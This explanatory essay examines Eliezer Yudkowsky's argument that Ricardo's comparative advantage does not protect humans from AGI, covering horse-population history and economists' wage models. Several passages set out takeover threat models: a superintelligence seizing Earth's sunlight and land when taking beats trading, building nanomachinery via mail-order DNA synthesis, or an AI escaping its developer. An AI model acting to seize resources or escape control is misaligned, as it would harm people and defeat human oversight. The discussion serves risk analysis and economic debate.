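# Yudkowsky's argument that comparative advantage will not protect humans from superintelligence

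## Comparative advantage and what happened to horses

Some economists and technologists argue that however capable AI becomes, humans will keep their jobs, or AI will at least leave them in peace. They cite the law of comparative advantage, set out by the English economist David Ricardo in 1817, which holds that both sides can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing critic of the race to build advanced AI, replies that the law does not guarantee people a living wage or protect them from dispossession.

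Wages and survival are separate questions, but people often offer an answer to one as an answer to the other. The wage question is whether anyone would still pay a person enough to live on once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can. The survival question is whether a superintelligence would trade with people or take what they have. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans, individually and together, at essentially every cognitive task.

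A producer has an absolute advantage in a good if it can make the good with less labour, or less of some other input, than another producer needs. AGI could in principle have an absolute advantage over people in everything. Comparative advantage depends only on opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative given up when a resource goes to one use. If a surgeon spends an hour typing, the opportunity cost is an hour of surgery. The producer who gives up least to make a good has the comparative advantage in it. Nobody can have a comparative advantage in everything, because a country that gives up few buns for each hot dog must give up many hot dogs for each bun.

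### Hot dogs and buns

Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates comparative advantage with hot dogs and buns in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch, so Freedonia has the absolute advantage in both. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and works alone, Freedonia spends 18 hours on the hot dogs and 8 on the buns, for a total of 26. Sylvania spends 30 and 20, for a total of 50.

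If Freedonia now sends Sylvania 30 buns in return for 15 hot dogs, it has to bake 60 buns, which takes 16 hours, but only has to make 15 hot dogs, which takes 9. Its total drops to 25 hours. Sylvania bakes no buns and makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. Everybody eats what they ate before, but Freedonia works one hour less and Sylvania works five hours less.

Both countries gain from trade because their opportunity costs differ. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could bake 2.25 buns and Sylvania could bake 1.5. At any exchange rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog, Sylvania gets more buns for a hot dog than it could have baked in the same time, and Freedonia gives up fewer buns than it would by making the hot dog itself. (Yudkowsky uses a rate of 2.) If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at both jobs, the range of workable rates would stay the same. The law appeals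 to people thinking about AI because the size of the machine's lead does not by itself eliminate the gains from trade.

The proof assumes, among other things, that each country can refuse to trade. A party's outside option is what it has if it refuses, and Sylvania's is the old 50-hour routine. A deal that Sylvania is free to turn down can't leave it worse off than that. But the guarantee fails if Freedonia can simply take Sylvania's land, and the dispute over human survival is about that case.

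Yudkowsky also objects that the arithmetic takes the workers' survival for granted, treating everyone's labour as something that "just ontologically goes on existing". Sylvania's 45 hours are included in the total whether or not the workers are fed.

The law also doesn't determine whether the gains cover anyone's subsistence cost, the income or resources a worker needs to stay alive. Suppose a Sylvanian who works a ten-hour day needs goods worth 25 buns to survive. The worker can make 15 buns a day, or specialise and make 10 hot dogs, which sell for 20 buns at Yudkowsky's price or 22.5 at the highest price Freedonia would pay. Trade raises the worker's income by a third to a half, as Ricardo would have predicted, but that income is still less than 25 buns, so the worker starves.

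The Sylvanian in that example would also have starved without trade. An offer to trade can't make someone starve if they can live without trading. The risk falls on those with no self-sufficient life to go back to, which includes most people who live on wages, as well as working horses.

### How fast the horses went, and how

Yudkowsky uses horses as a counterexample because Ricardo's law did not keep them from being sent to glue factories when cars arrived. American records are good enough to check how well the comparison holds.

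For most of the industrial age, the numbers of engines and horses grew together. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, puts the number of horses in the United States at 4.3 million in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920. Accounts of the later decline differ. One common account puts the population 70% below its peak by 1950 and 85% below by 1960. Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the essay *Horses* (2025) that 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The data on horses and mules in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) are close to the first account.

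| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Fall since 1915 |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 | |
| 1915 | 26.5 | |
| 1920 | 25.2 | 5% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 29% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 47% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 71% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 88% |

The number of horses fell by about 60% between 1930 and 1950, so Jones's figure is too high for those two decades. A fall of about 90% is right for the whole period from the First World War to 1960. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) dates the peak on farms to 1918, at 26.7 million, which hardly changes the percentages.

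The number of horses off the farm fell much more abruptly. Olmstead and Rhode cite federal estimates of 3.45 million in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. The number fell 89% in fifteen years, as cars and trucks replaced horses on the streets. Jones's figure of 90% in twenty years would fairly describe these horses if its dates were earlier.

Engines replaced farm horses one job at a time. Steam traction engines had been around since the 1870s, but they weighed over 30,000 pounds, sank into wet ground and sometimes exploded. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* finds that steam power on farms grew far less than animal power did. The first petrol tractors, on sale from 1902, were nearly as heavy. They could plough, which took about 60% of the year's power in wheat growing, and so could Henry Ford's small, cheap Fordson of 1917. But they couldn't weed between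 rows of growing corn or cotton, as International Harvester's Farmall could from the mid-1920s. Rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, let tractors take over hauling, and a smaller tractor of 1934 made sense for a southern farmer with one mule. In 1940, about four-fifths of farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules, but according to Olmstead and Rhode, most farms no longer needed them a few years later.

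Slaughter explains only part of the fall in the number of horses. Most of the early decline happened because people bred fewer of them. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of rearing a colt. When the ratio of price to cost drops below one, it is cheaper to buy an existing horse than to raise a new one. The ratio dropped sharply in the early 1920s, and breeding dropped with it. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed studs peaked around 1915 and had typically fallen by more than two-thirds a decade later. By 1931 the Department of Agriculture was warning that breeders produced only half the colts needed to keep the population level. The average age of horses rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

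Slaughter came later. According to Department of Agriculture figures in Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), federally inspected plants killed about 19,000 horses and mules in 1940, equal to 6% of that year's fall in numbers. From 1948 to 1958 the share averaged about 40%, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats. The yearly figures add up to roughly 3.4 million animals slaughtered from 1940 to 1958, while the population fell by 11.4 million. This ratio overstates slaughter's share of all deaths, because foals replaced some of the animals that died, but it also leaves out any killing outside inspected plants. Olmstead and Rhode attribute some of the restraint to affection, since many farmers kept their old horses after buying a machine.

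All this fits Ricardo's law. The surviving horses had a comparative advantage in light jobs on small plots where a tractor would have earned its owner least, and farmers kept using them there. In 1956 horse-drawn machines still did about 12% of the planting done with corn and cotton planters, although Csorba found that two-thirds of the farms that worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days a year. But a comparative advantage in these jobs could not make it worthwhile to raise more horses.

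Keeping horses also had an opportunity cost. A mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, and in 1915 the country's horses and mules took up 93 million acres. By 1960 they needed only 5 million. Farmers had switched the rest to feeding people, and had also freed about 80 million acres of pasture, mostly for cattle.

The history of horses has to be used with some care as a guide to what might happen to people. Nobody breeds workers for sale, so the mechanism that removed most of the horses has no direct human counterpart. But people could face the same underlying condition as the horses, which could still do useful work but no longer earned enough to cover the cost of their keep and replacement.

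### Leontief's warning

Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, compared workers to horses decades before the present argument about AI. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979), he used horses to show how misleading figures for output per worker can be. If the harvest stays constant while the number of horses falls, output per horse rises every year until the last horse leaves the farm. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't prove that workers are getting harder to replace.

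Leontief went further in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the website Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He argued that computers were starting to do mental work as engines had done physical work, so the role of humans in production would shrink as that of horses had. A worker displaced from one industry was no more assured of a place in another than a horse was. Lower wages could delay the replacement of workers, just as smaller rations of oats might have delayed the replacement of horses by tractors, but wages can fall only so far and machines keep improving.

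The oats argument holds up well against later research. By 1925 the real price of a grown horse was less than half what it had been in 1915, and tractors were making feed cheaper by freeing land. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that the tractor made draft animals more competitive for a time, especially in the South. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, yet horse prices there had halved in five years, partly because northern farms and cities were getting rid of their animals. Low prices kept mules in use in the South for a couple more decades.

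Leontief did not think people would share the horses' fate. "Human beings are not horses", he wrote in the 1979 article, since they can reason and vote. He added in the 1983 chapter that the country could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture if they had been able to join a political party. On this view, political power protects people by letting them claim an income that the market no longer pays them.

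Leontief's warning soon looked wrong as a forecast of mass unemployment. In September 1982, when the American unemployment rate was above 10%, he wrote in *Scientific American* that unemployment was ratcheting upwards from one business cycle to the next. It did not keep climbing. In Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), the economist Timothy Taylor counts several later periods with unemployment at 5.5% or lower, and notes that Leontief said very little about the new industries and jobs that technology creates. Taylor does credit Leontief with seeing that the gains might go to a few, given how far inequality has risen since.

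Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give the best-known economic reply in *The Race Between Man and Machine* (2018). In their model, automation takes over old tasks while other technologies create new and more complex ones, in which humans have a comparative advantage and horses had none. The history of the tractor supports this. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it had cut the labour American farms needed by about 1.7 million workers. Many of those who left the land found jobs in factories and services, but there was no comparable new work for horses. As Acemoglu and Restrepo make clear, their reply holds only if new tasks keep appearing and people are markedly better suited to them than machines are. AGI, by definition, could also do roughly all the new cognitive tasks, so forty years of experience with computers that could not do them is weak evidence about the effects of AGI.

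Jones's essay is about timing. Engines improved steadily for some two centuries, and for most of that time horses were unharmed. Then engines became good enough to replace them, and horse numbers fell quickly. Jones expects something similar with AI, where smooth progress would give workers little warning of when it will match them. The mistaken 90% figure doesn't undermine this argument. Horse numbers kept growing through eighty years of better steam engines, and anyone extrapolating in 1910 would have missed the coming decline. On farms, though, the replacement took about four decades, largely because horses live a long time and early tractors could do only some of their work. Farmers' purchases changed more abruptly. By the mid-1920s, outside the worst years of the Depression, horses made up only 15 to 30% of the pulling power added each year, while they still supplied most of the power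 already on American farms.

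## Yudkowsky's argument from 2013 to September 2024

At first, Yudkowsky largely agreed with the economists. When American and European unemployment stayed high after the 2008 financial crisis, some news reports blamed AI. He disagreed in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013), a dialogue with an imaginary questioner.

He also used hot dogs there, but to explain automation rather than trade. In his example, each hot dog takes two units of labour and each bun takes one, so 30 workers supplying one unit each can make ten hot dogs and ten buns. A machine then halves the labour needed for a hot dog. In standard economic theory, five of the twenty people making hot dogs move to buns, and the same 30 workers make fifteen of each. Someone who thinks the amount of work is fixed would instead expect ten workers to lose their jobs. Yudkowsky pointed out that something like this reallocation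 happened over four centuries, as farmers fell from 95% to 2% of the population in developed countries and the other 93% found different work.

Automation also seemed a poor explanation for a sudden slump, because it had been advancing steadily and made no leap in 2008. Yudkowsky suspected that something had gone wrong with the way people find new jobs. His candidates included tight monetary policy, occupational licensing and high effective tax rates on low earners. Germany had about twice as many robots per person as the United States, yet its unemployment fell from 11% to 5% between 2006 and 2012 after it reformed its labour market. (Other things were going on in Germany too, as he admitted, so this is only suggestive.)

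One commenter objected that nobody on Main Street would hire a kid with an IQ of 70, even if he was honest and willing to work. Yudkowsky apparently replied by asking why nobody could employ the kid "in his area of Ricardian comparative advantage", for instance doing laundry, as employers once did. Eleven years later he attacked people for relying on the same law. The two positions are compatible, because people were still doing laundry in 2013 and the reply left open the possibility that AI might eventually take that work too.

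The questioner asked whether AI could eventually do to people what cars did to horses, which lost their jobs for good when their marginal productivity (the value that one more horse adds) fell below their cost of living. Yudkowsky didn't dispute the history. For a future in which AI improves slowly, passing levels equivalent to an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90, he deferred to a model by the economist Robin Hanson. In that model, computers at first raise wages by making people more productive at the jobs they still do. Later the machines take over so many jobs that wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Upgrading the workers might not help. Yudkowsky noted that engineers can now design a rig to amplify a horse's muscles, but that this took about a century longer than the Model T, and a plain car is much cheaper.

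Even so, when the questioner asked whether AI would eventually cause mass unemployment, his guess was "a moderately strong 'No'". He expected that an AI able to do most human work could also improve itself, and would far surpass human intelligence before employers could replace everyone. Businesses are slow to adopt new technology, but that wouldn't delay an AI rewriting its own code. The resulting superintelligence would either be good to people, who would then have no reason to worry about jobs, or take them apart for their atoms, "after which human unemployment would be zero". He compared asking about its effect on the job market to asking how the Moon crashing into the Earth would affect trade between America and China.

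This is a forecast about the order of events, and it doesn't reassure workers if the order turns out differently. If, for a decade or two, AI can replace most employees but can't overpower anyone, Hanson's model applies. Milder trouble could come sooner. The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Yudkowsky that the machines of the industrial revolution got going in the 1770s or 1780s, but British workers saw no big wage gains until the 1840s. Yudkowsky hadn't listed that possibility, and he added it to the dialogue in August 2013.

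By the start of 2024, Yudkowsky was commenting on job losses from AI that was far from superintelligent. In the newsletter *AI #45*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a thread in which Yudkowsky recalls how people used to dismiss such losses by saying that a fraction of AI revenue could compensate those who lost out. He called this "utter empty talk" and doubted that OpenAI would ever work out who had lost a job and send them money. This only partly answers Leontief's hope that people, unlike horses, can claim an income through politics, because Yudkowsky was talking about voluntary payments by a company, while Leontief had in mind what voters can force a government to do.

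Two months later, Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) used comparative advantage to argue that people could keep well-paid work. Smith, an economics writer, later suggested capping the share of energy that data centres may use. Yudkowsky's response, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #57*, clearly separated the question of wages from that of survival. Yudkowsky called the reasoning "locally valid as a matter of economics", but said that people would need a rather different regulation to stop superintelligences from "just illegally killing you". It would have to prevent anyone from creating them, since he didn't think people could defeat them afterwards or play them off against each other.

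### The price of Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky's fullest statement of his views on horses and Ricardo's law of comparative advantage is a post from September 2024, which began as a thread on X. He was answering a claim common among effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. They argue that the solar system is so large that superintelligences will have no use for Earth's resources and will leave it alone. The person whose tweet prompted the thread had explicitly rejected the idea that anyone could make an AI care about people, so their case for human safety depended entirely on the size of the solar system.

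Yudkowsky responds by putting a price on Earth's share of the sunlight. He imagines a superintelligence building a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun that captures all its light. To keep Earth alive, it would have to leave a hole in the shell. The cost of the hole is easy to check. At Earth's distance *d*, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*², and Earth blocks a disc of area π*R*², where *R* is its radius. Earth's share is therefore

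*R*² / 4*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky's own figure is 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same fraction of the $170 billion belonging to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, is $77.18.

Arnault could easily spare $77, but he won't send it to just anyone who asks. Similarly, Yudkowsky thinks a powerful mind would by default not give up even a tiny fraction of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. Even if Arnault gave money away at random, any particular thing would almost certainly get nothing, because he could fund only about 2.2 billion things at $77 each, and there are far more possible things than that.

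The argument from comparative advantage is that humans could offer something in return. Yudkowsky likens this to planning to get $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 of enjoyment from your cookie, he won't pay $77 for it if he can buy one for less from someone else.

A cheaper seller can ruin Sylvania too. Selling a hot dog for less than 1.5 buns isn't worthwhile for Sylvania, so if a third country starts selling them to Freedonia for 1.4, Sylvania loses its customer. Ricardo's law doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep buying from Sylvania.

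In the case of sunlight, the rival seller is the superintelligence itself. People could pay for Earth's sunlight only by turning it into something the superintelligence values more than what it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky says it would be "rather odd" if they could. Present technology gives some idea of their disadvantage. An ordinary solar panel turns about 20% of the sunlight that falls on it into electricity, while crops typically store about 1%, and people have to eat most of what they grow before they can do any work.

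A person might still have something to sell that no machine could copy. But the argument would fail only if that thing were worth more to the superintelligence than whatever else it could do with the sunlight that reaches Earth.

### Hay and land

Yudkowsky gives two historical examples of outcomes that Ricardo's law doesn't rule out, one for each of the two questions about AI. People sent horses to glue factories after cars arrived, because buying a horse enough hay to live on isn't always profitable. When Europeans reached the Americas, they did not always find it more profitable to trade with the people living there than to take their land.

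The horse example is about wages. An employer stops paying for labour that brings in less than the worker needs to live on, and nobody has to attack the worker for this to happen. The worker may still have savings, a pension or a vote, any of which could be enough to support them.

In the American example, Native Americans lost land they could have lived on without trading with anyone. Their skill as farmers or hunters did not protect them, because the settlers wanted their land more than their goods. Savings and pensions would not protect people from this threat either, because whoever can take land can take those too.

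The stronger side's choice between trading and taking can be written as a comparison. Let *G* be what the stronger side gains from trade, *V* what it could get out of the weaker side's resources, and *C* the cost of taking them, including any fighting and any damage to its reputation. If it is purely selfish, it will take them whenever

*V* − *C* > *G*.

In the hot dog example, trade saves Freedonia one hour of work. If Sylvania's fields would save it three hours and seizing them would take one, Freedonia does better by seizing them. Trade may become less attractive relative to conquest as Freedonia's lead grows. If Freedonia becomes a thousand times faster at everything, the same trade still gains it only the equivalent of 3.75 buns, but it may be able to produce far more from the fields than before.

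Yudkowsky doesn't estimate *C* in the 2024 post. His reasons for thinking it is small are in the 2013 dialogue, where he describes a superintelligence that works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, and uses the products to build microscopic machinery. After that, it can arrange atoms however it likes without trading with people. If he is right about this, taking is the better option even when *V* is small. If a superintelligence would face a long and difficult fight, people's ability to resist matters, and the sunlight arithmetic isn't enough to answer the question.

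Yudkowsky compares sunlight to the cropland that fed American farmers' horses. People need sunlight to stay alive, but a superintelligence could use it for something else, as the farmers did with the land. He writes that the world would be a nicer place if trade were always more profitable than taking what others have.

### Why one superintelligence would want all of it

Yudkowsky's argument depends on at least one superintelligence wanting all the sunlight. If every superintelligence took only a few gigawatts, Earth would be fine. He gives some simple reasons, and then some technical ones, to expect that at least one would take more.

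Yudkowsky argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and never bothered anyone, OpenAI would regard it as a failure and build another. He says that even many easily satisfied AIs wouldn't prevent someone from building one that wants more, just as people who retire after earning a million dollars don't prevent Elon Musk from existing.

Yudkowsky also thinks that commercial pressure selects against easygoing AI. Companies advertise that their systems will cure cancer and ageing, and solving such problems requires noticing mistakes, backing up and trying again. Developers who train AI on harder and harder problems are therefore, by default, also training it to be persistent. An AI that gives up early earns less money, so its maker will keep looking for one that doesn't. If OpenAI lost interest, Meta or some other company would carry on. The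 only solution he sees is an international treaty to shut down the development of superintelligence everywhere.

Yudkowsky expects some readers to think of a clever friend who has no wish to rule anything. He replies that nobody has ever offered the friend the universe, so the friend hasn't shown that they would turn it down.

Yudkowsky uses Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, as an example of a system that persists without anything like human emotion. It fights for every pawn because that is part of searching for winning moves. Someone could write a version that lets its opponent have a pawn or two once a win is certain, but that would take extra work.

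Stockfish illustrates well how a program can be relentless without anyone having made it greedy. It is weaker evidence that an AI would want all of the Sun's output, because Stockfish's goal is limited to the chess game. It never tries to acquire more computers to play better. Yudkowsky's argument requires an AI that not only works tirelessly on the tasks people give it but also has goals that extend beyond them.

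His technical reasons are meant to support that step. One concerns satisficers, agents that accept any plan they expect to turn out well enough, while maximisers look for the best plan available. A satisficer's goals don't rule out building a maximiser to do its work, since that could also turn out well enough. For a very lazy agent, it could even be the plan that takes the least effort. A lazy AI might therefore build a tireless successor or rewrite itself into one, so laziness is not a dependable safeguard. Yudkowsky says only that a lazy AI might do this, not how often it would.

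His other technical reason is that training is likely to produce goals that aren't limited to a certain place, period or amount of effort. He argues that a goal covering everything in an AI's model of the world is simpler than one with an extra part that limits it. If training left an AI with a hundred different goals, and even one of them were always slightly better satisfied by using a little more energy, the AI would have a reason to enclose the whole Sun. The argument depends mostly on the claim that unlimited goals are simpler and that training will therefore tend to find them, for which he gives no evidence.

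Yudkowsky prefers that readers not focus on the technical versions, because in his experience people misunderstand them more easily and then believe they have refuted them. He says any real refutation should also work against the simple arguments. The simple arguments make it likely that somebody will build very persistent AI, but they don't establish how far-reaching its wants would be.

A superintelligence that wanted all the sunlight might still have to share it with rivals. That would help people little unless a rival had its own reason to protect Earth's share, and a rival that only wanted more light for itself would have no such reason.

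### What Yudkowsky leaves for other arguments

The post's title is an unconditional prediction that superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight, but in the text Yudkowsky concludes this only about superintelligences that "don't care about you". He says he is refuting a single step in someone else's argument, the inference that Earth is safe because the solar system is large. He believes that AI companies do not know how to make a superintelligence care about people, but calls this "a different and longer argument" and doesn't make it in the post.

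Yudkowsky also does not claim that Arnault has never done any good. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and that condition matters far more than his $170 billion. Yudkowsky has much less money and could still spend $77 on a Lego set if he felt like it.

If a superintelligence did want to keep people alive, it could do so with a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of that sunlight. On the scale of Arnault's fortune, this is less than a twentieth of a cent. That covers only the energy bodies use. Growing the food with ordinary crops might take a hundred times as much light, which would raise the amount to about four cents.

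In comments added after the thread, Yudkowsky complains about the replies. Some people accepted that superintelligences wouldn't give up sunlight for no reason, but said this didn't matter because the AIs would love people as parents love their children. He predicts that if he had argued against that claim first, someone would have replied that the solar system is large.

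## The dispute over wages since March 2024

In an article of 17 March 2024, Noah Smith accepts that AI may one day do every job better than any person can, as many technologists expect. He still thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that most people would keep well-paid work. He assumes, as is usual in this part of the debate, that people own the AI and that property rights hold. On those assumptions machines take nothing by force, and the remaining dispute is over the price of a day's human work.

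His example is a one-hour medical appointment. A unit of compute, the computing power AI runs on, can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it there gives up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medicine. The human doctor has no other work nearly that valuable, and so keeps the job.

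Smith's argument depends on what he calls a producer-specific constraint, a limit that applies to one kind of producer but not another. AI needs chips and people don't, so as long as chips are limited, someone has to choose which jobs to use them for. Smith adds that a society made rich by AI could pay well for the remaining human work. If output per person reached $10 million a year, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

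Readers objected that compute would become too cheap. Smith replied that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI, so the opportunity cost of using it never falls to zero.

### A ceiling on wages

An opportunity cost above zero may still be too low to live on. Suppose a person does *h* tasks a day and a machine can do each one for a cost *c*. No employer has a reason to pay more for the person than for the machine, so the daily wage *w* has a ceiling:

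*w* ≤ *h* × *c*.

If a machine does each task for $0.05, a worker who does 20 tasks a day can earn at most $1 a day. If scarce compute raises the machine's cost to $10 per task, the same worker can earn up to $200 a day. The worker is equally skilled in both cases, and Ricardo's law holds in both.

The price of an hour with Smith's doctor also has a ceiling. If one AI appointment is worth five human ones, an hour of the doctor's time can't sell for more than a fifth of the price of the compute. When the compute sells for $2,000, the ceiling is $400, so the hour could still sell for the full $200. If investors keep adding chips until another unit of compute earns only $50, the ceiling falls to $10.

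Whether a worker can live on the wage also depends on why the machine is expensive. Say a person needs $20 a day to live, and half of that pays for energy, including the energy used to grow and transport food. If a shortage of chips raises *c* from $0.05 to $10, the worker can earn up to $200 and live well. But if energy is the machine's only cost and its price rises 200-fold, the worker can still earn at most $200 but needs $2,010 to live. Smith's argument therefore works only if compute stays scarce for reasons that don't also make food, land and energy scarce.

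Smith saw this problem, and he explains the horses the same way. Feed got cheaper, he notes, but stables took up city land and horses took up people's time, and motor vehicles gave owners better uses for both. With AI, he thinks the contested resource would be energy. AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. He gives milder precedents, such as farms that use most of the Colorado River's water while nearby households sometimes go short.

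In 2024 he doubted this would happen. He expected governments to step in, and he thought chips would stay scarce even if they didn't. His evidence was Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But computing has become vastly cheaper over the same decades in which factories became more expensive, because each new generation of factory produces so much more of it.

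The blogger Steve Newman questioned Smith about this by email that month and posted the exchange as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman asked why an owner who cared only about wealth wouldn't put everything into making more AI. A farm robot could clear land for a chip factory, and a solar farm could replace a field of crops. Compute is limited at any given moment, but investment raises the limit, and feeding workers uses resources that could raise it faster.

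Smith answered that this "depends on technological considerations" and agreed that the world could go on building chip factories. He said a government could protect human jobs with a single rule limiting the energy that goes to data centres, or it could nationalise natural resources and pay everyone a share of the proceeds, as Alaska does with its oil fund. Smith and Newman eventually agreed that people would have plenty of work if natural or legal limits held back the supply of AI, and that people with a share of the wealth wouldn't need jobs. Without any of these, much of the population could become destitute, although Smith added that this would happen only if AI could replace every human skill. Newman didn't expect a serious natural limit on the supply of AI.

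When Smith republished the article in 2026, he wrote at the top that he had only ever said people might keep good jobs, and that one reason they might is a constraint on AI that doesn't apply to humans. That is a fair description of the 2024 text, although the headline was stronger. His policy recommendation changed more. In 2024 he called it an open question whether governments would need to intervene, and he now presents the article as a case for some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres use, even if not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

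A limit of this kind would protect food and heating better than it protects wages. If engineers learn to run a task on a hundredth of the energy, the same allowance covers a hundred times as many tasks, and the machine's cost per task can fall again.

### Are people like horses?

Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, argued in an essay that AGI would not make human labour worthless. He pointed out that workers have received 50 to 60% of national income for at least 200 years, through repeated waves of automation. He also noted that low-skilled workers had not become destitute as they came to compete with millions of more capable people, which he credited to comparative advantage. Critics raised horses as a counterexample, and Tabarrok (2025) answers them in *What About The Horses?* with three differences between horses and people. He now attributes the rise in wages more to technology and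 investment than to comparative advantage.

He first considers whether AI is a perfect substitute for people, which it is only if it replaces the same number of them in every job. If one system can do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists, people can specialise in economics and produce more than before. By contrast, he says engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything.

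But farm tractors were much better at some jobs than at others, and that didn't save the horses. Tabarrok also concedes that producing more doesn't guarantee higher pay, because the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises.

The speed at which AI can multiply makes such a fall more likely. It takes about twenty years to raise and train a worker. Matthew Barnett, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, points out that the number of AI workers can grow as fast as factories turn out hardware. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard model in which, with technology held fixed, the wage is proportional to

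*L*^(*a*−1) × *K*^*b*,

where *L* is labour, human and artificial together, *K* is physical capital such as roads and factories, and *a* and *b* measure how much each contributes to output. Take *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by 100 and capital stays the same, wages fall by 84%. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages return to where they started.

The next difference Tabarrok points to is that people, unlike horses, can use technology and capital. Farmers still make a living although food has become cheap, because they can use tractors. Barnett agrees that this could keep wages up for many years, even after companies deploy AGI widely. But he worries about inputs that investment can't produce, such as land. If land's share of output is 0.1 and capital's is 0.3, a hundredfold increase in both labour and capital leaves wages 37% lower, and technology has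 to improve by 58% to make up the loss. Technology can't keep improving forever, because growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and labour became scarce again. Barnett argues that AGI would remove this floor, since machines could keep working for the cost of their electricity. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

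The economist Philip Trammell is less sure that wages would fall. He notes that natural resources receive only a small share of income today, so their scarcity has a weak effect on wages while conditions are close to today's. He also criticises the common argument that nobody will hire a person if a robot can do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour can do a day's work, it becomes more valuable, and its price may rise. That would raise the ceiling on wages, but it would also make the energy people need for food and heating more expensive.

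Trammell's analysis also weakens Tabarrok's point about capital. More investment helps workers only if some of it goes into tools that people use. If robots that work without people become a much better investment, owners may move their money out of those tools, and wages can fall towards zero even when land is plentiful.

Finally, Tabarrok expects people to own the AI and to spend much of the income on things other people make. Google made a lot of research almost free, and people spent the gains on restaurants and health care. He thinks a taste for handmade goods and legal limits on AI would also help. But he thinks this could fail if fairly expensive robots of human-like intelligence replace many workers without making society much richer, or if people spend most of their income on status goods that only AI can make, perhaps in virtual worlds.

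But the income from AI goes to its owners. Someone without shares, land or savings has to sell the owners something, and may not get enough for it to live on. Charles Dillon replies to arguments from comparative advantage that it guarantees a person work but not enough to eat, and readers raised his reply under Tabarrok's earlier essay. Tabarrok accepts that his case is "not a mathematical deduction".

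Owning investments could keep people out of poverty even if their wages fell. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, predict that full automation will make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence, but still leave most people much better off because they also have income from other sources, such as investments. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in predicting that most people will benefit. That prediction also depends on who owns investments, or on governments sharing out the returns.

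### What the formal models find

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing each one requires. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, which rises exponentially, and only people can do the rest. On the tasks machines can do, a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labour. In this model, new occupations combine existing tasks and don't add new ones. Prompt engineering, for example, combines tasks such as writing a request, reading the answer and deciding whether to try again.

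Automation at first raises wages, because machines take over some tasks and people become the bottleneck in the rest. Later, workers crowd into the few remaining tasks and wages fall. If there are *k* units of capital per worker, human labour stops being scarcer than capital once machines can do a share *k*/(1 + *k*) of all tasks. In one illustration *k* is 10, so the threshold is 10/11, or 91%, and wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before automation reaches the threshold.

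Korinek and Suh also simulate four paths over time, in which people save and invest as automation advances.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
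| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always need people | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

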